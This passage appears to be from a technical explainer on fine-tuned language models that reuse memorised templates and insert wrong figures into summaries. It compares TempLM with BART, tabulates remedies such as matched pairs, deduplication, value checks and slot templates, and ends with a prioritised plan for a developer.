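For restaurant descriptions, the system groups templates by the fields they need. A similar system for company summaries would choose a template with a revenue slot only when the input had a revenue field.

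The researchers tested BART and TempLM on 54 restaurant descriptions with unfamiliar names and places. They checked the outputs by hand and found that 83.3% of BART's were unfaithful to the input, compared with none of TempLM's. Some of BART's errors closely match template overfitting. For example, it ignored the given location and wrote "city centre", a value from the training set. In other errors it confused the fields, for instance by calling Central Park a restaurant. The 83.3% includes both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how often BART reused templates.

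Explicit templates made the text less like human writing. On ordinary restaurant inputs, TempLM, which uses such templates, scored 61.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while BART scored 66.2. On biographies, the overall difference was only 0.5 points, but TempLM did clearly worse than BART on another measure for biographies of spies.

The templates are short enough for people to inspect. TempLM used about 470 for restaurants and 80 for biographies. People need to inspect them because about 5% of the restaurant templates contained a fixed value instead of a slot.

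This approach suits data that already has named fields. The firm's paragraphs don't have them, so another program would first have to extract the revenue, number of depots and other details. If that program extracted a wrong figure, the template would reproduce it.

### Which remedies to try first

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Failure that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Much better choices about when to answer, but no count of reused templates | Creating and checking pairs, more needless refusals | The model omits facts or finds another shortcut |
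| Varied wording | Much higher accuracy under changed rules in two games | Writing the variants | Values that stay the same in every version |
| Removing near-duplicates | Less verbatim memorisation in pre-training | May delete useful contrasts | The same figure in differently worded examples |
| Untrained judge | Higher overlap with reference texts | Extra inputs and another round of training | Common stock phrases that look natural |
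| Early stopping or penalties | 55% to 70% less verbatim memorisation | Performance loss of about 5% to 8% | Short templates learned in the first epoch |
| Averaging with the base model | Slightly better ratings for general answers | Possibly weaker task style | Habits found throughout the training set |
| Checking values | Few missed currency sums in a small human comparison | False alarms | Omissions and numbers attached to the wrong item |
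| Sending inputs without amounts to the base model | An estimated 49% to 58% fewer flagged summaries | Loss of house style | Invented sums when the input has amounts |
| Choosing among summaries | Indirect support from the untrained judge | Extra generation and scoring | No faithful summary to choose |
| Templates with slots | Unfaithful outputs fell from 83.3% to 0% on 54 inputs | Less flexible text, need for structured data | Errors in the extracted values |

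A developer could start with the remedies that are cheapest to test and easiest to reverse:

1. Prepare test passages with some facts changed and others removed, then run both the fine-tuned and base models on them. Repeat this test after every change.
2. Add a check on values, which protects users while the developer looks for the cause. Where the base model writes acceptable summaries, use it for passages without amounts.
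3. If the model uses LoRA, scale down the correction and see whether the stock figures disappear before the useful style does.
4. Clean the training data by limiting repeated values and removing near-duplicates. Then add matched pairs for every type of document and retrain from the base model.
5. If the template remains, vary the wording, train for fewer updates or try self-distillation with a teacher that has not learned the template.
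6. Use slots for facts that must be exact, such as revenue or a drug dose, and let the model write the surrounding text. Keep the check on values, because the model can still add figures outside the slots.
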